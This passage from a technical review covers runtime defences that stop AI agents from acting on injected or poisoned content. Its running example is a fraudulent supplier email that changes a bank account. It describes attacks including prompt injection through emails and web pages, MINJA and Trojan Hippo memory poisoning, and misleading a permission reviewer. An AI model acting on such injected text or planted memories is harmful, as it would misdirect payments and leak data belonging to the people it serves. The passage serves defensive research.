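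Girrens and Wang use labels for results that an agent keeps between requests. Their multi-request version of AgentDojo includes attacks that take effect only during a later task. With the labels enforced, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

Stored labels also prevent false corroboration. E1 and E2 both give account B, which looks like agreement between a database and a document, but their recorded origins show that both values came from emails sent in the supplier's name. If one person sent both emails, there is only one source. The finance manager's approval (E5) may not be independent evidence of the account either, because the manager could have checked the invoice against the altered record.

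The runtime would miss all of this if a clerk had read the email and typed in the new number by hand. The database would show the clerk's name and the time of the change, but no link to the email. The company could require a recorded source for every change of bank details and treat the new number as external until someone confirms it.

The company can restore trust through endorsement, a deliberate and limited decision to raise an item's level. An employee could call the supplier on a number that was on file before last week's email arrived. If the supplier confirms account B, the runtime can raise the level of that one field and record who made the call. The email stays in the list of origins because the confirmation does not change where the account number came from.

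## How does the runtime decide which actions an item may support?

The runtime can check each argument of a tool call against its own rule, then check whether the call as a whole has the evidence and approval it needs. A simpler policy gives each action class a single minimum trust level. With the four levels from the invoice example, that policy might look like this.

| Action class | Example | Lowest trust level the policy accepts |
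|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching the mailbox | External |
| Drafting | Writing a reply for someone to review | External |
| Sending | Emailing a supplier | User |
| Paying | Paying an invoice | User |
| Changing payment details | Editing a supplier's bank account | Trusted |

This policy is too coarse because one call can combine values from several sources. The March payment takes its account number from the supplier record (E1, trusted) and its amount from the delivery record (E3, tool output). The lowest level in the call is tool output, so the policy blocks a payment the company owes. Lowering the trust level required for payments to "tool output" would allow this payment, but then the account number could also come from any tool's output.

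The same problem arises when a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her manager.

| Case | Source of the recipient | Source of the body | Lowest level in the call | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task as the user asked | User | Web page | External | Allow |
| An attack planted in the page | Web page | Web page | External | Block |

Both calls have the same lowest level, so a rule based on that level must either block the user's task or allow the attack. Fan and colleagues use these two cases to prove that no monitor with one label per tool and one decision per call can decide both correctly.

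### A rule for each argument

Their runtime monitor, PACT, gives every argument one of six roles, and each role has a default rule.

| Role | What the argument does | Examples | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Sets where the action takes effect | Recipient, web address, account | User level or higher |
| Command | Determines what the tool executes | Shell command, query that changes a database | Trusted or user level, depending on the tool |
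| Credential | Gives access | Password, API key | Trusted |
| Content | Carries text | Message body, summary | May accept external |
| Selector | Picks out an object | Identifier, filter | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Changes how the tool behaves | Overwrite flag | Cautious default |

The rules for a tool t form a contract:

C_t = (ℓ, {a₁, …, a_k}, o)

Here ℓ is the contract's level of detail, a₁ to a_k are the rules for the tool's k arguments, and o sets the trust level and origin of whatever the tool returns. Each argument's rule has six parts:

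a = (name, role, τ_min, F, R, D)

τ_min is the lowest trust level the argument accepts, and F is a set of forbidden origins. R lists obligations, which are conditions that must hold before the call can go ahead. D lists the procedures that may excuse a failed check.

A contract can be written at four levels of detail. L0 requires every argument to be trusted, L1 applies one threshold to all arguments, L2 gives each argument its own rule, and L3 adds the procedures in D. A company can therefore start with a crude contract that blocks too much and refine it later.

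A value v carries a tag with its origins O(v), its trust level τ(v) and its open obligations B(v). When the runtime combines two values, it merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

A value made from two sources takes the lower of their trust levels. It also inherits every obligation still open on either source, so an agent cannot remove an obligation by copying a value into a longer text.

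Before a call runs, PACT makes three checks on each argument:

1. Its trust level is high enough: τ(v) ≥ τ_min.
2. None of its origins is forbidden: O(v) ∩ F = ∅.
3. No obligation in B(v) ∪ R is still open.

If any check fails and no procedure in D excuses the failure, the runtime blocks the call.

A contract for the company's `pay` tool might contain these rules.

| Argument | Role | Minimum trust | Forbidden origins | Obligation |
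|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Target | Trusted | None | None |
| Amount | Control | Tool output | Supplier's email | Someone has confirmed delivery |
| Note | Content | External | None | None |

The account rule is stricter than PACT's default, which would accept any account number the user typed. The amount doesn't fit any of the six roles well. It is not a destination, but a wrong amount can be as costly as a wrong account, so the company has to choose its own minimum trust level for it.

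The amount also shows why the second check is necessary. Suppose a scanning tool reads the emailed invoice and returns 4,800, and the tool's contract labels everything it returns as tool output. The amount passes the first check but fails the second, because its origins still include the supplier's email.

### Raising the level of one value

Suppose the supplier really has moved to account B. The emailed number is external, so the `pay` contract refuses it. At L3, a trusted procedure can endorse the number by issuing a certificate:

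d = (r, s, ρ, τ_max)

The certificate names the failed check r, the procedure s that looked into it, the argument roles ρ it covers, and the highest trust level τ_max it can give. Applying it to v creates a new value with this tag:

⟨O(v) ∪ {s}, min(τ_max, τ_cert(s)), B(v) \ {r}⟩

τ_cert(s) is the level the company assigns to the procedure itself, and B(v) \ {r} removes only the obligation that the procedure settled.

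For account B, the procedure could be a call to the supplier on a number already on file. If the company rates such calls as trusted and sets τ_max to trusted, the runtime can accept account B as the account argument. The certificate covers only the target role, so it could not let the same email supply a command or a password. The formula has no expiry date, and a company would probably want to add one.

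### What PACT's tests measured

Fan and colleagues first gave the monitor correct labels for 17 scenarios, nine legitimate and eight attacks. They compared PACT with their own simplified versions of FIDES and CaMeL.

| System | Legitimate calls allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| FIDES (simplified) | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL (simplified) | 33.3% | 100% |
| PACT at L2 | 100% | 100% |

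The researchers built the scenarios around calls with mixed sources, which PACT is designed to handle. The simplified competing systems in the comparison make one decision per call, whereas the published FIDES and CaMeL can treat a recipient differently from a message body. The result supports having a rule for each argument, but it is weak evidence that PACT is better than either published system.

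The AgentDojo test is more realistic because software wrote the contracts and inferred where each value came from. The test used 97 user tasks and 27 attack goals.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, PACT | Attack goals reached, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 2 of 27 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 3 of 27 |
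| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 1 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 1 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 3 of 27 |

With the last three models, which the paper describes as the strongest, PACT blocked every attack and completed 38.1 to 46.4% of the tasks. That is 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL, which also blocked every attack. For the first two models, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in one place and 100% in another.

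The gain in completed tasks is better supported than the perfect security score. Without any defence, only one to three attacks succeeded against each model, so PACT had very few to stop. All five models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

Automatic labelling is PACT's main weakness. On 20 real tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, the software assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and the right provenance 77.4% of the time. Consistent errors, such as treating all account fields as ordinary text, are much more dangerous than random ones. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of roles at random, PACT still blocked 90.5% of attacks and allowed 91.0% of legitimate calls. When they labelled every target as content, it blocked only 40% of attacks.

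The researchers consider labeling a tool's output as more trustworthy than it is the most serious remaining error, because later checks rely on that label. People can avoid some of these errors by writing the contracts themselves. In a seven-day trial with 15 tools, setting up the contracts took 75 minutes. PACT then blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls, though the trial was small.

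### What argument checks leave open

PACT does not stop an attack that persuades the model to choose a harmful tool and call it with trusted values. For example, an email might lead the agent to cancel a genuine order, using the order number from the company's own database. PACT also allows harmful text in an argument that is permitted to contain external content, such as a fraudulent link in a message body.

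Permission to read a value does not imply permission to send it. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that privacy rules in the prompt did not reliably keep models from putting protected personal details into tool calls.

A payment can also pass every check on its arguments even if nobody has shown that the company should make it. The `pay` contract includes one condition that helps show this, confirmed delivery. Most actions need several such conditions, and the runtime needs a way to decide whether the evidence meets them.

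### When is the evidence sufficient?

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies EBL-Core, a set of rules for the last point at which software can refuse an action. For each fact an action requires, the policy defines which kinds and sources of evidence count, how recent they must be and how to handle conflicts. The runtime gives each required fact one of five statuses: VALID, UNKNOWN, MISSING, EXPIRED or CONFLICT. Only VALID satisfies the requirement, so an agent cannot proceed merely because it looked for a delivery record and found nothing wrong.

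The obligations come from two policies. The root policy sets requirements that nobody can override locally, and the operational policy can only add to them. If Q_K is the first set of obligations and Q_P the second, the runtime may allow an action only if

Status(q) = VALID for every q in Q_K ∪ Q_P

A company's head office could require approval for every payment above 1,000. A department could require a second approval but could not remove the first. The runtime must also confirm that both policies permit the action and that the action fits the user's request.

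VALID means the evidence meets the stated rules, but a forged delivery record could still meet them. The four other statuses block the action, though the appropriate response differs. The agent can search for a MISSING record or refresh an EXPIRED one, while a person may need to resolve a CONFLICT.

The developers tested EBL-Core with a small money-transfer program. All 34 fixed cases and 15 further checks gave the specified results. This shows that software can carry out the rules, but the test did not involve a real payment system.

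### Requirements that grow with the consequences

*Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) bases the obligations an action must meet on its possible consequences. Requiring the same evidence for every action would slow small tasks and leave large ones poorly protected. The paper's policy considers how severe the harm could be, how far it could spread, whether anyone could undo it, how uncertain the observations are, what else depends on the system, and how plausible a bad outcome is.

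In a simple version of the policy, each obligation applies once the action's risk reaches a set threshold. If nothing else changes, higher risk can add obligations but never remove them. For example, a payment of 40 might need only a current supplier record, while a payment of 4,800 might also need a delivery record and an approval.

He and Yu's evaluator marks each obligation as satisfied, violated or unknown. Conflicting evidence of equal standing leaves it unknown. The runtime then chooses one of five outcomes:

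- **Permit** if the evidence satisfies every requirement.
- **Deny** if the agent lacks permission or the evidence shows that a required condition is false.
- **Defer** if evidence is missing, and tell the agent what to obtain.
- **Escalate** if the action still needs a person's approval.
- **Abort** if the runtime cannot finish the evaluation within its limits.

Deferring is useful because agents often act before they have finished investigating. A plain refusal would stop the premature payment, but it would not tell the agent to fetch the delivery record.

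The tests used 13 simulated scenarios in which an agent switches a database over to its backup copy. Seven versions of the controller each ran every scenario 30 times, for a total of 2,730 trials. None of the trials used a language model. The table shows three of the versions.

| Controller | Trials | Completed without harm | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks permission only | 390 | 180 | 180 |
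| Also checks current conditions | 390 | 120 | 30 |
| Cognitive Admission Control | 390 | 120 | 0 |

The count of 180 harmless completions includes switches made after the agent had lost permission. All 30 harmful actions in the second row came from one scenario, in which three sources approved the action but shared a hidden fault. Cognitive Admission Control refused these actions because its policy included a map of which sources shared faults. In the other scenarios, an ordinary check of current conditions did as well as Cognitive Admission Control. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking current conditions, but preventing those 30 harmful actions depended on someone having mapped the shared faults correctly.

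### A verdict on the whole bundle

A bank deciding whether to release a transfer may receive its evidence from another company. Schrock (2026), in *Action Evidence Graphs and Evidence Policy Replay for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-AEG)*, proposes a format for such evidence and a way to judge it. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document rather than an adopted standard. Version 00 is dated 2 July 2026 and expires on 3 January 2027. The draft comes with a reference implementation but no study of how well the method works in practice.

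There are five possible verdicts. If several apply, the highest in this list takes precedence:

1. `unverifiable`
2. `conflicted`
3. `stale`
4. `missing_evidence`
5. `admissible`

The verdict "admissible" here means that the whole bundle of evidence is sufficient under the policy. Elsewhere, "admissible" describes an item that may support a class of action, even if the action needs more evidence. The draft leaves open whether to rename the verdict "sufficient".

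The party relying on the evidence supplies the policy, because a sender could choose a weak one. Under the draft, the verdict is `missing_evidence` if the sender withholds a required item, and `unverifiable` if the sender claims a link between two items that the items themselves do not contain, even if the rest of the evidence is sound.

In the draft's wire-transfer example, the bank requires three items, each with its own age limit.

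| Item | Issued | Age limit | Too old after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a named person | 12:00:00 | 5 minutes | 12:05:00 |
| Permit from the policy system | 12:00:05 | 10 minutes | 12:10:05 |
| Proof of which software is acting | 11:30:00 | 1 hour | 12:30:00 |

At 12:03, the verdict is `admissible`. The approval reaches its age limit at 12:05, and after that the verdict is `stale`, even though nobody has changed or withdrawn anything. For a change to a supplier's bank account, the draft requires approval from more than one person.

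### Freezing the call before checking it

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the runtime freeze each call before checking it, because a check is useless if the agent can change the call afterwards. The runtime stores each argument's value, or a reference to one exact version of a file, and later checks read only what it stored. If an argument refers to something the runtime can neither copy nor identify by version, the runtime refuses the call.

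The runtime then works out what the frozen call would do and compares those effects with the user's request. The request sets limits on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and time, and nothing the model writes can widen them. If a user asks the agent to pay up to 5,000 for the March invoice, a late fee claimed in an email cannot raise that limit.

PACE has two configurations. The certified one traces how outside text could have influenced a dangerous call, blocks those routes, and checks the final call's effects. The tested one can restore a call blocked for outside influence if the effects check approves it, and it can repair some calls without checking them again. The paper's proofs therefore don't cover everything the tested system did.

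The researchers ran the tested configuration on eight benchmarks with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B. It had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Against AgentDojo's most successful type of attack, it cut the rate from 100% to 8.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 48% to zero for Qwen. Its weakest result was against an enhanced attack in InjecAgent, where 30.8% of attempts still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers wrote a separate policy for each benchmark, so these results may not carry over to a policy that a company writes without knowing the tests.

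### Approving one exact call

An approval that refers only to "the March invoice" could apply to either account. The runtime can avoid this by hashing the frozen call and having the manager sign the hash.

```
call     = pay(account = A, amount = 4800,
               invoice = "March", request = 7319)
approval = manager's signature on h(call)
```

Just before payment, the runtime hashes the call again. If the account has changed to B or the amount to 4,900, the hash no longer matches the approval and the runtime refuses the call. The invented request number gives each payment its own hash, even if two payments have the same account and amount.

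The approval screen should show the account and amount from the frozen call. If it shows only the model's summary, "bank change confirmed", the manager could sign the fingerprint of a payment to account B without seeing the account number.

The runtime must also record that it has used the approval, because the fingerprint would still match a second time. EBL-Core handles this with a grant, a separate permission to carry out one exact action. A grant starts as issued and can become consumed, expired or revoked, but it can never return to issued. In each of 100 trials by Wu and colleagues, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded.

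*From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens without such protections. Its system, WTB, controls how agents publish their work. Each approval covers one version of the material, so a new version needs a new approval even if its content is identical. The researchers ran 120 prepared cases with the full system and then removed one protection at a time.

| Version tested | Unsafe actions in 120 cases |
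|---|---|
| Full system | 0 |
| Does not tie the work to one exact attempt | 12 |
| Allows reuse of approvals | 12 |
| Treats permission as continuous after someone revokes and restores it | 6 |

The researchers designed the cases to expose these faults, so the counts do not show how often they would occur in practice. A separately written database guard with the same checks also passed all 120 cases. The protection comes from the checks, which a company could build into its existing software.

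### The decision on the March invoice

The runtime can now decide between the two payments. Each payment's note quotes the supplier's invoice number from the email. The manager's approval, E5, is a signature on the fingerprint of the payment to account A.

| Part of the call | Requirement | Payment to account A | Payment to account B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Trusted | Passes: A comes from E1 (trusted) | Fails: B comes from E2 (external) |
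| Amount | Tool output or higher, not from the supplier's email, delivery confirmed | Passes: 4,800 comes from E3 | Passes: 4,800 comes from E3 |
| Note | External | Passes: the text comes from E2 | Passes: the text comes from E2 |
| Approval | Signature on this call's fingerprint | Passes: E5 matches | Fails: E5 is for a different call |
| Decision | Every part must pass | Pay | Refuse |

The model's summary, E4, adds no support for account B because it came from the same email. If E5 were only the message "approved", the runtime could not match it to a specific payment and would have to request the manager's approval again.

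A manager's signature on the payment to account B would not be enough either. It would meet the approval requirement, but the account number would still have come from an email. Likewise, He and Yu do not let an approval override a separate requirement that the evidence shows is unmet. To pay account B, the company would have to confirm the new number and endorse it.

The conflict between E1 and E2 does not block the payment to account A under this policy. Only a supplier record can establish the account, so a contradictory email cannot give that obligation the status CONFLICT. But the supplier may have changed banks, so the approval screen should also show the discrepancy. A cautious company could require someone to resolve it before any payment, but false invoices could then cause delays.

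### Legitimate work that the checks block

Stricter checks usually block some legitimate work, and the amount varies greatly between tasks. *PACE* tested parts of its system separately on a subset of cases with Qwen-3.8-27B. Blocking routes of outside influence alone reduced completed AgentDojo tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%. The full system completed 67.2%, mainly because its check on effects could restore calls that the influence check had blocked.

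On the AgentDyn subset, the full system completed 33.3% of tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defence. The paper's headline claim that PACE reduces task completion by at most three percentage points comes from the full benchmarks and does not hold for this subset. A company should therefore test a policy on its own tasks before relying on average benchmark results.

Missing evidence causes a similar problem. In one of He and Yu's scenarios, switching to the backup was safe, but the source that could have confirmed this was unavailable. Their controller refused to switch in all 30 trials. Refusing was correct under the policy, but if the main database had failed, every refusal would have prolonged the outage. For urgent actions, the company needs a second source or a person who can decide.

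### Actions in the wrong class

The checks also depend on someone putting the action in the right class. He and Yu limit their guarantees to correctly classified actions and warn that reading can cause harm. A search sent to an outside service can disclose a customer's name, and a heavy query can slow down a live database. The table of action classes at the start would allow both on external evidence because it applies the same rule to all reading.

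The tested version of PACE has a similar weakness. It can release a call without the full checks if the tool's description labels every effect as reversible and the call has no outside recipient or lasting effect. PACE could therefore release a permanent deletion without those checks if someone has wrongly labelled it as reversible.

Some argument names can also mislead, since `query` may contain harmless search text in one tool and a command to delete records in another. PACT therefore assigns `query` a role separately for each tool and treats it cautiously when its meaning is unclear. A company could apply similar caution to action classes by putting every new tool in the strictest class until someone has reviewed what it does.

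### Changes between the check and the action

Suppose the runtime reads account A from the supplier record at 10:00, a clerk corrects the record at 10:10, and the payment goes out at 10:20. The payment goes to the wrong account, even though the evidence was sound when the runtime checked it.

An expiry time reduces this risk. He and Yu's certificate for an action expires no later than the first piece of evidence behind it to expire. If the delivery record is valid for a day and the supplier record for five minutes, the certificate lasts five minutes at most. That would stop the 10:20 payment, but not one sent at 10:04 after a change at 10:03.

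The runtime can also look for changes just before acting. PACE keeps one counter for changes to its recorded state and another for changes to policy, and cancels the call if either counter has changed since the check. EBL-Core requires the policies, evidence and context to be the same as when the runtime made its decision. This requirement is safe, but an unrelated new item in the evidence set can force the runtime to decide again.

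*From Evidence to Effect* tested such changes by altering permissions while an agent's call was running. The runtime blocked all 12 runs in which the change affected the work the agent was trying to publish, and allowed all 12 in which the change was unrelated. The runtime has to distinguish relevant changes from unrelated ones, or it will either miss a revoked permission or stop work needlessly.

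Even a last-moment check leaves a short gap before the action takes effect. A database can close the gap by checking the record's version and making the change in a single step. The company cannot do this because no single step covers both its own supplier database and an outside bank. It can only keep the gap short by reading the supplier record immediately before sending the payment.

The bank's reply may also get lost, so the runtime can't tell whether the payment went through. WTB addresses this by giving each outside action a unique key, which the receiving system accepts only once. The runtime can then use the key to check the payment's status with the bank. If the payment went through, the runtime collects the receipt. If it did not, the runtime checks the permissions and evidence again before retrying. If the bank cannot confirm either outcome, the payment stays pending.

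## Can text written by a model count as evidence?

Text written by a model can count as evidence if the runtime can check it against something the model did not write. Without such a check, an agent can use the text to decide where to look or as a reason to stop and ask, but should not use it to justify a payment. In the March invoice case, the model's summary (E4) reads "bank change confirmed", although nobody had confirmed the change. The wording would have been the same if someone had, so an agent could not detect the error from the summary alone.

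### Five kinds of model text

The right check depends on what the text claims.

| Model text | Example | What it can support unchecked | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the agent's own actions | "I called the supplier" | Looking for a record of the call | The runtime's log or the tool's receipt |
| Summary of sources | "Bank change confirmed" | Reading and drafting | The passage behind each claim |
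| Inference | "Only 40 of the 50 boxes arrived, so 3,840 is due" | A further lookup or a query | A calculation or test run by ordinary software |
| Message from another agent | "Our finance agent approved this" | A request for the evidence behind it | The items the other agent relied on |
| Verdict by a model acting as judge | "This invoice looks genuine" | Sending the case to a person | The judge's results on cases with known answers |

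*RAILS* puts an agent's unchecked report of its own work in its lowest class, SELF. The runtime usually has better evidence, because it carries out every tool call and can keep the receipt. A receipt, once found, supports the next action, and the agent's report then adds nothing. The runtime can also repeat a lookup to check the answer, although the record may have changed in the meantime. But a receipt such as a phone log can show only that the agent called the supplier for four minutes, not that the supplier confirmed account B.

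To check a summary, the runtime traces each claim to a passage in a source. Code can do this for account numbers and exact quotations, but a person or a model has to judge whether a paraphrase is fair. Under the minimum rule, a summary that passes still gets no higher trust level than its sources. E4 doesn't pass because the email gives a new account, but no source states that anyone confirmed it. Tracing also misses omissions. For example, "The supplier asks for 4,800 for the March order" is accurate but leaves out the new account number.

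Inferences vary the most in how well they can be checked. If the order was for 50 boxes at 96 each and 40 arrived, the runtime can multiply 40 by 96 itself and use its own result, which is as reliable as the price and the delivery count. Similarly, running the program can test a coding agent's claim that it fixed a fault. But if a model infers from a genuine-looking letterhead that the supplier changed banks, the runtime has nothing to recalculate, and the inference is only a reason to investigate.

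Even if a message from another agent carries a valid signature, the receiving runtime should request the items behind it and classify them under its own policy. The items must also relate to what they are offered to support. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) give the example of a verification code that belongs to one order but is sent in support of another. Their runtime rejects the code because the order numbers differ.

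### The strict position

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, argue that trust in evidence must come from its source and provenance, never from a model's description of it as trustworthy. Their framework evaluates advice that language models give to operators of industrial plants. The software works and includes plant profiles for a chemical reactor and a distillation column, but the paper reports no results for any model.

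The software turns each piece of advice into a record of the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence cited and the authority claimed. The record must then pass five checks:

1. It is complete and well formed.
2. Its evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
3. It shows enough understanding of the hazard to justify the action, or passes the decision to someone else.
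4. The action is within the adviser's authority and follows procedure.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A record that fails any of these checks gets no overall score, so a persuasive explanation cannot make up for a bad sensor reading. The model cannot widen its authority by claiming that the situation calls for it. Fixed rules and simulations, rather than another model, determine whether a record passes.

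The argument for this position is that a mistaken model or an attacker can write "verified" as easily as a correct model can.

### What a complete ban would exclude

A company could go further than ADMITBench and bar all model text from supporting consequential actions, but this would rule out a lot of ordinary work. When a model reads an emailed electricity bill and fills in a payment form, the amount it enters is model text. For the March invoice, the runtime can take the amount from the purchase record instead, but many bills don't have one.

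Some model text is also more accurate than its source. Suppose an invoice lists items costing 2,400, 1,600 and 800 but wrongly gives the total as 5,800. A model that writes "the items add up to 4,800" is right, but the minimum rule would still rank its sentence no higher than the invoice. Ordinary code can add the three numbers, and its result deserves more trust than either the model's sentence or the printed total.

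A complete ban is therefore too broad, but ADMITBench's main point still holds, because in each of these examples the model's text becomes useful when something else can confirm it. ADMITBench also accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper actions when the evidence is poor. Model-written text that raises doubts can reasonably trigger those actions with less support than a payment would need, since a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken payment.

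Under the strict position, the summary (E4) is an unsupported model assertion and cannot support a payment to either account. A more permissive policy would split it into two claims. One is that the invoice names a new account, which code can verify by comparing E1 with E2. The other is that someone confirmed the change, for which the runtime finds no record. The agent may use the verified claim to draft a query to the supplier, but it cannot use the unverified one as support, so neither policy allows a payment to account B.

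### How model text gains trust in memory

Suppose the agent saves "bank change confirmed" to its long-term memory and retrieves it when the next invoice arrives in April. By then, the email is no longer in the model's context. If the runtime did not save the note's label and lineage, the supplier's claim looks like something the company's own agent established.

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (NeurIPS 2025), Dong, Xu and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit this with an attack called MINJA. The agents they tested store past requests and the model's reasoning in a memory shared by all users, then retrieve similar ones as examples for new requests. The attacker was an ordinary user who could send requests but could not edit the memory directly.

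In the health-record tests, the attacker's requests led the agent to write and store reasoning that treated one patient's data as filed under another patient's number. When a different user later asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved that reasoning and looked up the second patient instead. In the other tests, the attacks swapped medicines or shop products, or shifted the answers to multiple-choice questions.

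| Agent and what the attack changed | Model | Planted records stored as intended | Later requests misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, patient number | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, medicine | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, product | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping, product | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, answer | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
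| Multiple-choice questions, answer | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, 98.2% of the attempts to plant a record succeeded, and 76.8% of the later requests went wrong in the way the attacker intended. The health-record and shopping agents did their other work almost as well as before, so a company watching only general performance would probably not have noticed the attack. The shopping agent stored only runs that its user found satisfactory, which offers little protection when the user is the attacker.

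*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works even when the user and the attacker don't share a memory. A single email plants an entry in the long-term memory an agent keeps for a user. The entry has no effect until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as finance, and then it causes the agent to leak data.

### Does a fuller memory protect the agent?

MINJA's success rates depend heavily on what else is in the memory. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient-number attack on a health-record agent with two smaller models. They compared an empty memory with one that already held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient. They also varied how many records the agent retrieved for each request.

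| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o-mini | Attacks that succeeded, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six correct records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six correct records | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

The tests in the last two rows used four planted messages instead of two, but that change alone made little difference. With Llama, nearly all the planted records still entered the memory. They rarely affected the answer when the agent retrieved only three records, but did so more often when it retrieved ten.

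Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder in a hospital system with millions of records. Their evidence is thin, because they tested 50 wordings of the attack on a single pair of patients, and their agent found records by comparing spelling, while MINJA's agents mostly compared meaning. In the original study, Dong, Xu and colleagues also increased the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100. The success rate of attacks on patient numbers fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but attacks on medicines still succeeded 88.9% of the time, and those on the GPT-4o shopping agent 97.8%.

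The two studies also filled the memory with different things. MINJA's harmless requests had nothing to do with the target, whereas two of the six records in the later study concerned the targeted patient. Correct records about the same subject may protect the agent. If so, an attacker would find it harder to divert payments meant for a supplier with years of history than for a new one.

### Screening what goes into memory

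A runtime can use a model to screen each entry before storing it. Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that gave every candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1, based partly on a model's assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave each a perfect score of 1.0, although 54 of the 82 were planted. The planted entries scored well because the score measured how convincing the model found them. The design also lowers scores as entries age and checks them again at retrieval, but at the usual cutoff of 0.5 these steps would have removed none of the 54.

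Dong, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for malicious requests before they reached the agent. With an instruction written for the patient-number attack, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 such attacks but none of the 135 attacks on the shopping agent. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests to the patient-number agent.

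In August 2026, the security company Forcepoint proposed a different arrangement, in which the runtime treats every memory as untrusted and stores it as an object with metadata. The metadata includes the memory's origin, the type of source, whether a user confirmed it, and a risk score, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026). The score rises if the text tries to shape future behaviour or introduces an unfamiliar supplier, contact or web domain. Payment instructions and bank details add more to the score, whatever their source. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the software holds the new one until the user confirms it.

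In Forcepoint's example, an assistant reads a web page with hidden text that names a fake travel agency as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact and recommends the agency a month later, when the user's flight is cancelled. Under the proposal, the memory would still link to that page, and its score would be higher because the company is unfamiliar.

The record of origin is the stronger half of this proposal, because an attacker can try to lower the risk score with plain wording. For example, a note that one patient's data is now under another number doesn't sound like an instruction. Checking for contradictions would help with E4, since the supplier database still gives account A, but it would not help with a new supplier that has no earlier record. Users who are asked to confirm many doubtful memories tend to approve them. For bank details, the rule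 already used for the March payment is simpler, since it takes the account number from the supplier database and not from memory.

### Models that judge support

ToolFence uses a model to judge whether a request such as "settle what we owe Acme for March" covers a particular payment, and uses code for everything else.

Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and the approved tool descriptions. It lists the calls the task needs and where each sensitive argument must come from, such as the request or the output of a named tool. Code then checks every call against this list. If the agent needs a call that isn't on the list, another isolated model reviews the proposal and may add a limited permission. The agent then has to propose the call again, and the code checks it as usual. An approval the agent remembers from an earlier task counts as data and gives no permission.

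With the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. On AgentLAB, where the attacker spreads the deception over many records in a long task, the attack success rate fell from 76.3% to 29.4%.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what the models and the code each contributed. These results are for Llama 3.3 70B on tasks with planted tool outputs and memories.

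| Version | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Model reviews per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% | 0 | 1.0× |
| A model judges every call | 42.0% | 7.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| Full ToolFence | 44.3% | 5.1% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| Without checks on where arguments come from | 45.0% | 24.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
| Without model review of missing permissions | 35.8% | 4.8% | 0 | 1.5× |

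Most of the protection came from using code to check the arguments. The model's reviews mainly let the agent finish tasks that the original list had not fully anticipated. Without those reviews, the agent completed fewer tasks than one with no defence. This is some of the best evidence against banning model judgements altogether, although the model was granting permissions here, not confirming facts.

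The reviewing model can still be misled. In the long tasks, attackers made a harmful step look necessary, and the reviewer sometimes approved permissions that were too broad. In another test, the system accepted five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Because the number came from the user, checking its origin could not reveal the fraud.

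### Learning to weigh provenance

PROVISO uses a controller that Yan and colleagues built, a network with 17.4 million adjustable parameters, instead of the opinion of a much larger language model. Every piece of text enters the network with a marker for its role, so the network receives a different input when the same sentence comes from a tool rather than the user. Nobody programs in the rule that outside text may supply values but not change the goal. The network has to learn from examples with known outcomes how much each source should count.

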